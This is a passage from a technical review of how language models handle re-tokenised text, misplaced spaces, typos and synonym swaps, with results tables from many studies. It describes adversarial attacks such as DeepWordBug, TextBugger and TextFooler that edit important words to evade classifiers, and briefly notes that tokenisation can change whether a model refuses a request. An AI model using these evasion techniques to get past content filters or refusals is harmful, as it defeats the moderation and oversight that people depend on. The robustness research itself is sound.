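The model with the highest clean accuracy also kept the largest share of that accuracy, but three models from different developers cannot establish a rule. Comparisons within a model family are better evidence. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* reports that, on easy science questions split into letters, Qwen 2.5 lost 24.5 points of accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points at 2 billion and 3.5 at 9 billion. But size alone isn't enough,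 since an early Mistral model with 7 billion parameters lost 58.4 points and ended at chance.

### Tasks where other tokens work better

Canonical tokens hide a word's spelling, so a model may do better on some tasks with a different split. *Broken Tokens?* built four such tasks and tested Llama 3.1 8B on them without further training.

| Task | Alternative tokens | Canonical (%) | Alternative (%) |
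|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words whose initials form an acronym | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choose the right description of a program | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

Arithmetic improves when digits are grouped from the right because each token then stands for billions, millions, thousands or units, as in a number written with commas. Llama's tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991, 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079, 913.

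The evidence for single characters is weaker. The researchers chose tasks where they expected an improvement, and on CUTE, an existing benchmark of word and letter manipulation, the same model's score fell 15.3 points from 68.0% when it was given single characters. Access to the spelling evidently helps with only some questions about letters.

### Why instruction tuning makes a difference

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant in several stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers. *Broken Tokens?* compares versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 from before and after these stages on requests split into single letters.

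The base models produced mostly nonsense. At best, 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. Some of the garbled text was still on topic. In reply to someone who wanted a recipe for guests, one model wrote that it was glad "that you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with changes to find out which part of it mattered. The spelling score below is the share of common words in the output.

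| Version of the fine-tuning | Spelling score |
|---|---|
| Normal: request and answer, with markers between them | 0.786 |
| Request and answer run together without markers | 0.070 |
| Markers kept, but placed in the middle of one continuous text | 0.181 |

It did no harm to replace the chat markers with a plain "Question:" and "Answer:", or to train the model to predict both the request and the answer. The model therefore needed examples in which the answer was separate from the request and some marker showed where the answer began.

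The proposed explanation is that base and fine-tuned models can both read the split words but process them as misspellings. A base model continues a text in the style it finds, so it follows apparent misspellings with more misspellings. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer fluently even when the request is badly written.

Two further tests support parts of this account. In the first, the models had to repeat a word that had been split into single-letter tokens. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so an inability to read such words doesn't explain the base model's trouble. The second test paired a correctly spelled word, split into letters, with a misspelled word in canonical tokens, and the models had to identify the misspelled one. The base version scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, close to the 50% expected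 from guessing.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a model that is bad at spotting misspellings would also score 50%. The test has no control in which both words have their usual tokens.

### Rebuilding words inside the network

Training gives a model some practice in assembling words from pieces, because tokenisers split many words in ordinary text. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, has a single token for ␣dictionary but encodes ␣dictionaries as ␣diction and aries. The model has to learn that the two words are related even though they share no token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* looks for evidence of the same process when every word is split into single letters.

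A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer updates one vector for every token. The method for detecting a recovered word works as follows:

1. The program splits a question into letters and gives it to the model.
2. At each layer, it compares the vector at each letter with the input vectors of the whole vocabulary and notes the five best matches.
3. A canonical token counts as recovered if it appears among these matches anywhere in the question.
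4. The recovery score is the share of the question's different canonical tokens that the program finds in this way.

If "the cat" were split into letters and a layer's matches included "the" but not "␣cat", that layer would score 50%. A match in the wrong place could inflate the score, so the researchers also ran a stricter version that counted a word only if the match occurred at that word's own letters. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

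The table gives the range over four sets of questions, taking the best layer for each set.

| Model | Words recovered (%) | Accuracy lost with letters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.1–55.4 | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.9–71.2 | 30.8–35.8 |

Whole words clearly reappear inside all three models, but the recovery score doesn't predict which model loses the least accuracy. Qwen had the lowest score, yet it lost about as little accuracy as Gemma. Its score was particularly low for long tokens, at 0.39 for those of five or more characters compared with 0.86 for those of two. Within a model family, stronger recovery in the early layers went with smaller accuracy losses. Neither of the two aspects of model design tested in the paper explained the differences between families.

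Finding a word's vector does not prove that the model uses it. The researchers therefore removed it, by changing the vector h at each of the word's letters:

new h = h − (h · w) w

Here w is the word's direction in the model's output vocabulary. If w has length 1, the formula removes only the component of h along w. This removal was applied from a chosen layer through the last one. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. In Llama, the early layers had recovered only about a quarter of the words, yet removing those words caused most of the drop in accuracy.

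The paper concludes that models need the recovered words early on and have already used them by the later layers. The results fit this conclusion, but starting the removal early also alters more layers, so it should do more harm anyway. Removing the directions of unrelated words from the same layers would show how much of the harm comes from losing the recovered words.

Models use attention to move information from one token to another. In a separate experiment, blocking attention among the letters of the same word lowered accuracy most when the block began in the early layers. Blocking it in only the first five layers reduced the recovery scores of all three models.

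In one example, a model given "What is the capital of France?" split into letters answered "Paris" with a probability of 0.9998. Blocking the letters of "France" from exchanging information lowered that probability to 0.18, with Rome at 0.17 and Berlin at 0.12. The model still produced a city, and usually a capital, but had lost most of the information about which country the question named.

### Differences between languages

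Most of this evidence comes from English. The only non-English test in *Broken Tokens?* is a small one in Chinese, where Qwen 2.5 7B lost 3.6 points on exam questions and 2.0 on maths problems when the text was split into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi extended the work to 27 languages and six benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and the average relative drop.

| Model | Canonical accuracy (%) | Drop, random (%) | Drop, letters (%) |
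|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Gemma's performance dropped least under random splits, while Qwen's dropped least when words were split into letters. Larger models again did somewhat better. On questions about a passage, random splits caused a relative drop of 14.6% in Qwen3 4B and 10.8% in Qwen3 14B.

Llama's drop of 23.8% is nearly twice the 12.3% implied by its result in *Broken Tokens?*, but the two studies used different sets of tasks, and the gap is smaller on the four kinds of task they share.

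| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, English (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, average across languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 18.5 | 24.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Grade-school maths | 14.3 | 27.5 |

The questions and prompts were not identical, so these pairs allow only a rough comparison. They suggest that language matters a lot for maths and less elsewhere, and that Llama was already fairly sensitive in English.

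The longer input could itself cause the losses, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with random splits that produced at most 5% more tokens than the canonical tokenization.

| Language | Canonical (%) | Other tokens, similar length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |

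They conclude that the performance gap largely persists. It does for Arabic and Hungarian, but it nearly disappears for English, Chinese and French. Even the Hungarian result may not mean that each moved boundary did more harm in that language. When a language's words already consist of several tokens, many boundaries can shift without changing the number of tokens, so sequences of similar length can differ from the canonical one in many places or only a few.

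Ghosh and Jyothi link sensitivity to fragmentation, measured as the average number of tokens per word. For individual science questions, they estimated how fragmentation affected the chance of a correct answer after a random split, controlling for whether the model had answered correctly with canonical tokens. The model did worse on more fragmented questions, with a coefficient of −1.11 for English and −0.97 for Chinese, but only about −0.14 for Italian and Basque.

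The link must disappear when a tokeniser already splits text almost into single characters. Qwen's does this to Gujarati, leaving about 13 possible tokenisations for an average sentence, compared with around 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's. When Gujarati science questions were split into single characters, Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.8%, and Gemma's fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Qwen's small loss is little evidence of robustness, because the experiment barely changed its input. Ghosh and Jyothi kept Gujarati and several similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

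### Two tokens for the same word

A model that reads unfamiliar tokens well may still handle them badly when it writes. Ayoobi and colleagues asked eleven open models to edit news articles with brackets around 5% of the words, excluding very common ones such as "the". The models had to replace each bracketed word and change nothing else. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, a model wrote the original word again using different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit and sort the cases into eight types.

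| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Leading space added or lost | ␣February, February |
| Space becomes a separate token | ␣Guy → ␣, Guy |
| Space becomes a line break | ␣However → line break, However |
| Word splits into pieces | unbelievable → un, bel, ievable |
| Name splits differently | Jub, ilee → J, ub, ilee |
| Word splits at a prefix or suffix | repaid → re, paid |
| Acronym splits | HIV → H, IV |
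| Final "s" splits off | rights → right, s |

The first three types involve whitespace, and the other five involve splitting a word differently. Whitespace seems to matter most. In Gemma 3 4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced one token with one other, and two single tokens can spell the same word only if they differ in something like a leading space. Another 19.7% of these edits used more tokens than before, and 2.3% used fewer.

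Phantom edits occurred in models of every size, and larger models were not consistently better at the task. Ayoobi and colleagues interpret these edits as a reasoning failure in which a model treats a new token as a new word. The experiment's design allows a simpler explanation for some cases. A word's token normally includes a leading space if the word follows a space, but not if it follows an opening bracket. A model that keeps the word but drops the brackets will therefore correctly change the token.

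They also blocked the particular tokens that had produced phantom edits. The share of phantom edits fell to between 0 and 5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. They infer from this that the models had been able to find replacements all along. That is plausible, but a model that cannot write the original word has to write something else, so the result doesn't show that it had mistaken the old word for a new one.

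The cases in which a model produced a word in unusual pieces are harder to dismiss. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* confirms that models give some probability to non-canonical output, and treats this as an avoidable mistake. Ruling out such sequences made several models better at predicting unseen text. Ayoobi and colleagues also sampled tokens partly at random, which produces unlikely sequences more often than always picking the most likely token.

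### A penalty for split words

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* asks a related question without moving any boundary: do models make more mistakes on texts whose canonical tokenisation splits more words, or splits them worse? The paper defines several penalties for a split word. The most successful one depends on how well the model could have predicted each piece:

penalty = weight × average of (1 − probability of each piece, given the text before it)

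Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs have a weight of 2, and other words, including names, have a weight of 1. A noun split into two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 has a penalty of 2 × (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 0.9. A word that is a single token has a penalty of zero. Context can lower the penalty by making a word's tokens easier to predict, as when a sentence mentions bacteria before "antibiotics".

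The researchers gave seven tasks to four models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested whether the questions a model got wrong had higher penalties than those it got right. When they used the highest penalty of any word in each question, the difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

However, the number of tokens in the question alone reached significance in 12 combinations, perhaps because long questions tend to be harder. A few results were in the opposite direction. For example, when Llama 3 8B judged whether one sentence followed from another, the questions it got right contained more split words on average.

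Rare words are a further complication because they tend to be both badly split and poorly learned. All four tokenisers break up the name of the Raysko Praskalo waterfall, and all four models gave the wrong answer when asked which country it is in, though they all placed Helsinki correctly. The waterfall's name probably appears so rarely in training data that the models would have struggled even if it had been a single token. The paper describes bad tokenisation as a weak cause and its evidence as a correlation.

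### Understanding a text and responding in the same way

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from treating reading and writing as the same ability. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat over 90% of words that were split into letters, but Llama 3.1's base model wrote mostly nonsense in reply to requests split in the same way. The partial token problem is also a writing problem, because the model has to continue a word in a way that never occurred in its training. Phantom edits are errors in output too, so they don't contradict the finding that instruction-tuned models can read non-canonical prompts. The tokenisation penalty comes from comparing different texts, so it can't show how moving the token boundaries would affect a single text.

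Ghosh and Jyothi found that short-answer tasks were more sensitive than multiple-choice tasks, while *Broken Tokens?* found the opposite. However, Ghosh and Jyothi's figures for Gemma with single letters don't follow their overall pattern, and they used only two short-answer tasks, compared with nine in *Broken Tokens?*. The choice of tasks may therefore matter more than the form of the answer.

A model with good average accuracy can still respond differently to the same text when its token boundaries change. Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time in 20 sentences, trying all 526 possible places, and measured how each split changed the probability of a fixed continuation in the base OLMo 2 7B model. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely, though 39% of the splits made it more likely. The worst split reduced its probability by a factor of about 56.

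Splitting up to 20 tokens in succession did increasing damage in every sentence, but at very different rates. Differences between sentences accounted for 43% of the variation in the results, while the choice of tokens to split accounted for 21%. An average over many texts can therefore look reassuring even if a few are fragile.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) likewise describes the invariance as substantial but incomplete. Models usually still understood the task when their prompts were split into different tokens, but their internal computation changed enough to produce new correct solutions. Wolf and colleagues note that a request's tokenisation can also affect whether a model refuses it.

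None of these experiments compared the same split word with and without a stray space, such as [the, ␣c, ␣at] and [the, ␣c, at], in the same model. That comparison would show how much of the harm from a stray space comes from splitting the token and how much from falsely marking the start of a new word.

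## Do space edits do more damage than typos or synonym swaps?

Like a misplaced space, a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym replaces its tokens with those of another word. If a misplaced space does more damage per edit than these changes, spacing needs its own tests rather than being treated as one more kind of noise. Researchers have tested all three kinds of edit, but mostly in separate experiments with different limits, so their effects are hard to rank.

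### Three early attacks

The best-known attacks date from 2018 and 2019, when many text classifiers still looked up whole words in a dictionary. Each attack first finds the words that matter most to the classifier's decision, for example by removing each word and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then edits those words, starting with the most important.

In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which swaps two adjacent letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one. For example, "Artist" may become "Artsit", "Arxist", "Artst" or "Articst". The only constraint is a maximum edit distance, which they set at 30 characters per text in the main experiments.

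Across eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and spam, the best version of the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value for a recurrent network that took whole words as input, and by 49% for a network that took single characters. On news articles, the word-based network's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%. These articles average 41 words, so the limit of 30 edits allows changes to almost three-quarters of the words in an average article. Editing random words under the same limit lowered accuracy only to 89.3%, so the attack depends heavily on choosing the right words.

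The type of letter edit made little difference. Most misspellings weren't in the dictionary, so the word-based network received the same "unknown" code whichever letter was wrong. Letter swaps did slightly less damage because each one used up two units of the edit distance. A subword tokeniser splits a misspelt word into pieces the model can still use, so these results are a poor guide to how typos affect current models.

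*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) added spaces and synonyms to the choice of edits. For each important word, it tries five edits and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most.

| Edit | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter | folish |
| Swap two letters | fooilsh |
| Use a look-alike character or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Use a word with a similar vector | silly |

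The sentence vectors of the whole edited text and the original must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Li and colleagues say they insert spaces only into words of fewer than six characters, because a longer word might split into two real words. Their printed examples, such as "f oolish" and "awfull y", don't follow this rule.

TextBugger succeeded on 100% of film reviews against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, changing 1.2% of the words for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. Against eight other sentiment systems, it succeeded on 66 to 97% of the reviews. It was somewhat less successful against systems that detect toxic comments, with rates of 58 to 82%.

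Li and colleagues also counted how often the program chose each edit. On film reviews, it chose the inserted space most often against Amazon's and Microsoft's services, and look-alike characters most often against IBM's service and fastText, a classifier from Facebook. On toxic comments, it chose look-alikes most often against every system. These counts compare space edits with typos and synonyms on the same words, but an edit could be chosen most often while doing only slightly more damage than the others.

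In a survey of 297 people, the edits hardly affected understanding. Participants classified 94.9% of the altered texts correctly, against 95.5% of the originals. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they spotted inserted spaces most easily and replaced words least easily. On film reviews, a spelling checker also corrected a larger share of the inserted spaces than of any other edit. With the checker, the attack's success rate fell to 20.8% against Amazon and 32.2% against Microsoft.

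The third attack, TextFooler, uses only synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it to produce fluent text with the original meaning, which they felt misspellings could not do. It handles each important word as follows:

1. It finds up to 50 candidates in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. Each candidate must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
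2. It keeps the candidates with the same part of speech.
3. It tries each one in the text and rejects those that change the sentence vector too much.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise, it uses the one that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word.

BERT, which was close to the state of the art at the time, did badly on all five classification datasets.

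| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

These figures look worse than most results for space edits on current models, but they come from attacks that may try hundreds or thousands of versions of each text. The space-insertion experiments described earlier placed spaces at random.

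### Do the synonyms keep the meaning?

An attack reveals an error only if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96 to 99% of successful attacks by TextFooler and three similar methods changed the meaning of the text.

Crowd workers rated 100 word replacements from each attack in context, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant they "somewhat agreed" that the meaning was unchanged. TextFooler did best, with an average of 3.47 and 24% of its replacements scoring above 5. BAE did worst, with 3% above 5.

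Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was valid. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two replacements is valid 5.8% of the time, and a text with three is valid 1.4% of the time. Averaging over the number of words each attack actually changed gave validity rates of about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

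The figure is therefore an estimate from ratings of single words, and its standard is strict. A review with several doubtful synonyms can still be clearly negative, and then the classifier's changed answer is an error. The calculation also treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too generous to the attacks, because the last replacement tends to be the weakest and people are less forgiving of several changes at once.

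They tested TextFooler with looser settings than its paper describes, allowing a word similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.7, which may have let in more bad synonyms. They also found that the program compared each new version of a sentence with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift a little with every replacement. Fixing this error cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. Adding stricter similarity limits lowered it further, to 7.5% and 11.1%.

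In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) reached a similar conclusion by examining 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, another of the four attacks, which takes its synonyms from a dictionary database. Only about 20% were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, and 75% were synonyms of a different sense of the word. For example, "commend" can replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" fits only the sense used in "recommend that you stay at home".

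Raw attack success rates overstate the damage from synonym swaps relative to space edits. A synonym can change the meaning of the text, so the model's changed answer may be correct. Inserting a space keeps every letter in order, so the right answer rarely changes and a changed answer from the model is nearly always a mistake. Deleting a space, however, can also change the meaning, as when "no table" becomes "notable".

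### Random noise at the same rate

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, avoided the problem of chosen edits by adding random noise to text at fixed rates. Their main noise types were random character replacements, dropped words, neighbouring-key typos, and scanning errors such as "rn" for "m". They reported no separate result for adding or removing spaces.

The study tested 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector so that a program can compare meanings. For the embedding models, the main score was how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors matched human ratings. For the language models, the study measured how far noise shifted next-token probabilities.

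The table compares dropped words with random characters. The spread is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over all noise levels. The other rows use a noise rate of 10%.

| Measure | Words dropped | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding score kept (%) | 87–89 | 51–63 |
| Search quality kept (%) | 92–97 | 56–77 |
| Token edits per original token | 0.09–0.11 | 0.66–0.86 |
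| Spread between embedding models (%) | 2.2 | 14.2 |
| Spread between language models (%) | 2.0 | 4.8 |

Tao and colleagues attribute both the greater damage and the wider spread to tokenisation. Dropping a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, whereas replacing a letter makes the tokeniser split the word again, often into several unrelated pieces. They measured 4 to 10 times as much token-edit distance from character noise as from dropped words, depending on the noise rate and the tokeniser.

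That ratio compares equal rates, though, and equal rates mean very different numbers of edits. Dropping 10% of words leaves 90% intact, but changing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, since each stays intact with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The gap is much smaller for single edits. Changing one character moved 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while dropping one word moved 1.0 to 1.7.

Token-edit distance is also an incomplete measure of harm. When Tao and colleagues compared edits with the same token-edit distance, the word edits moved a model's internal representation about three times as far as the character edits. Dropping a word removes information that the model can usually still recover from the remaining letters of a misspelt one.

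Differences between tokenisers account for part of the spread. Under character noise, the spread was 8.6% among embedding models built on BERT's WordPiece tokeniser and 5.6% among the MiniLM models. But there are only two MiniLM models, and because they come from the same family, they have more in common than their tokeniser. In a cleaner test, Tao and colleagues kept the share of damaged characters constant but grouped the damage into longer runs, which hit fewer words. As the runs grew from 1 to 12 characters, token-edit distance halved and the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

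They also turned four models into embedding models using identical training. One of them, CANINE, reads single characters, so a wrong letter changes exactly one of its inputs. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the three subword models kept 49 to 55%. Dropped words affected all four about equally. Splitting text into subwords evidently makes typos more damaging, but CANINE still lost 30%, so much of the damage has another cause.

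Larger language models were not more robust by this measure. With 10% of characters replaced, predictions shifted most in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B and 72B. However, a shift in probabilities doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, and the study measured accuracy under noise for only a few language models.

### Training on noisy text

Tao and colleagues then trained some of the models on text with errors. For a BERT embedding model, they replaced half of the training pairs with pairs of a clean sentence and a noisy copy. With 10% of characters replaced, the model kept 59% of its score, up from 52% without this training. Similar training cut the language models' average shift in predictions under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69.

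The effect on task accuracy was mixed. The table shows accuracy at sorting news by topic and at judging whether a film review is positive, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on noisy text.

| Model and task | Clean, ordinary → noisy training (%) | 10% noise (%) | 30% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, news | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 57 → 62 |
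| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 55 → 74 |

All four cases improved under heavy noise, but two got worse under light noise, which is more common. Clean accuracy also fell by three or four points in those two, although the paper describes it as unchanged. None of this training included misplaced spaces. In the embedding models, training on wrong characters helped only with wrong characters, so the gains here may not carry over to spacing.

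### Typos in reasoning tasks

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly. They altered a set share of the words in each prompt, either by replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. They also tested inserting fillers such as "um" or "you know", which lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact. Like Tao and colleagues, they did not test edits to spaces.

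The models answered yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about everyday physics (PIQA) and how a situation continues (HellaSwag), and maths problems (GSM8K). The table gives their average accuracy on the four benchmarks with one word in ten altered.

| Model | Clean (%) | Keyboard errors (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
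| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

Fillers barely affected accuracy, but typos lowered it substantially. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 9B fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with keyboard errors, and 56.9% with swapped letters. With three in ten words altered, the four open models averaged less than 40% under either kind of typo, compared with 74% on clean text.

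GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to keyboard errors with reasoning and 9.3 without, which is surprising because one would expect extra reasoning to help a model interpret typos. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but they tested the OpenAI models on only 100 questions per benchmark, so a difference of five points could be partly chance. On PIQA, the model lost fewer points with reasoning than without it.

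The size of these losses also depends heavily on the set-up. With keyboard errors in 10% of words, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points on GSM8K in the main test, 5 points in a later test with 500 questions and 38 points in another with 100. Sampling alone is unlikely to produce such wide gaps.

### Attention to broken words

For each token it processes, a language model divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens available to it. Zhu and colleagues found that the pieces of misspelt words received a disproportionate share, an effect they call attention diversion. In one GSM8K problem, keyboard errors raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the pieces of the misspelt words received 67% of the attention. Llama's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number it copied from the problem.

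However, diverting more attention did not mean more errors. Llama diverted less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ but lost several times as much accuracy on GSM8K. Reducing the attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, apparently because the model uses these fragments to identify the original word.

To separate the effects of the fragments and the attention, Zhu and colleagues ran each model on the clean and misspelt versions of a problem, then copied the attention pattern, the token vectors, or both from the clean run into the misspelt one. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy this recovered on 100 GSM8K problems with swapped letters. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

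| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Qwen3.5 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41 | −25 | −59 | −164 |
| Token vectors only | +56 | +25 | −27 | +21 |
| Both | +71 | +54 | +45 | −50 |

Restoring only the clean attention hurt performance, probably because it directed the model to places that still held the wrong content. Restoring both attention and content helped three of the four models but failed on Qwen, which had lost only 14 points to begin with. The margins of error are wide (41 to 103% for Llama's best result). The experiment is still good evidence that a typo damages both content and attention, so correcting only one is unreliable.

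### Numerals and scan errors

Which text a typo affects matters more than how many tokens it changes. Among GSM8K problems that a model had solved without typos, swapping letters or digits made 77% of the answers wrong if the swaps affected a numeral and 33% if they did not. In a further test, Zhu and colleagues used maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Damaging the relevant part lowered scores by 21.0 points, while damaging an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5.

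They explain that a number usually appears only once in a problem and can't be inferred from the rest. A simpler explanation, which they do not pursue, is that the edit changes the right answer. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and a model that then solves the problem as printed will get a different answer, which the test marks as wrong. Hauser and colleagues found the same flaw in synonym attacks. Changed numbers can't explain the whole loss, since a third of the answers also changed when no numeral was affected.

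Scan errors are the clearest evidence that fragmentation alone does not predict harm. The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions per benchmark. Fragmentation here is the number of new tokens divided by the number in the clean prompt.

| Edit (rate) | Fragmentation, GSM8K | GSM8K (%) | BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95 | 88 |
| Words that sound alike (0.2) | 0 | 94 | 89 |
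| Keyboard errors (0.1) | 0.035 | 90 | 89 |
| Swapped letters (0.1) | 0.048 | 79 | 89 |
| Scan errors (0.1) | 0.061 | 91 | 89 |
| Scan errors (0.2) | 0.154 | 93 | 91 |

Scan errors at the higher rate produced three times as many new tokens as swapped letters, but lowered the GSM8K score by 2 points rather than 16. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to scan errors leaving fragments that resemble ones the model has often seen, while swapped letters leave strange ones. That explanation would fit the results, but numerals could also explain the difference. None of the edits harmed this model on BoolQ, where the answer seldom depends on a single number.

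Across 4,160 answers from the study's four smaller models, however, fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether a typo would turn a right answer wrong, even after controlling for prompt length. A direct test was less convincing. When Zhu and colleagues padded prompts with neutral words to match the length of the misspelt ones, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2%, which fell between its scores with keyboard errors (64.2%) and swapped letters (68.2%).

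### Why repairing the typos failed

Zhu and colleagues tested several repairs on text with one word in ten misspelt. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's lost accuracy that each repair recovered.

| Repair | BoolQ, keyboard (%) | BoolQ, swaps (%) | GSM8K, keyboard (%) | GSM8K, swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | +30 | −10 | +13 | −29 |
| Warning the model about errors | −150 | −80 | −25 | −50 |
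| The model corrects the text itself | −600 | −620 | +50 | 0 |
| A 70B model corrects the text | +114 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst result came from having the 8B model correct its own input. Its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. The spelling checker tended to turn words with swapped letters into different real words, which can mislead a model more than an obvious misspelling.

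A purpose-built program that looked for rare, unexpected or fragmented words was better at finding errors than correcting them. It restored the original word in 67 to 70% of cases, but also changed 22 to 25% of the words it should have left alone. It did not significantly improve performance in any of eight combinations of model and task. No such program can repair a number with swapped digits, because the result is also a valid number.

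A misplaced space should be easier to repair than most of these typos, because it leaves all the letters in the right order. The spelling checker's success with TextBugger's inserted spaces is some evidence for this.

### What can be inferred about spaces?

A rough comparison between studies suggests that an added space does less damage per word than a typo. In *Brittlebench*, splitting about three words in ten with a space lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 14% of its clean value. Zhu and colleagues' figures for the same model, on the three benchmarks other than maths, show relative drops of 19% for keyboard errors and 17% for swapped letters, with only one word in ten affected. But the questions were different, and the model's accuracy had less room to fall in *Brittlebench*, where it was only 43% on clean text.

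Results for OpenAI's models are less consistent. GPT-5 lost 3.6 points in *Brittlebench* when about three words in ten were split. On the same three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost 11 points with keyboard errors but less than 2 with swapped letters, when one word in ten was affected. The kind of typo therefore matters as much as whether the edit is a typo or a space change.

In Lee and Lee's Korean experiments, deleting spaces did less harm than swapping letters, but the two conditions had unequal numbers of edits, so it remains unclear which kind of edit is more harmful.

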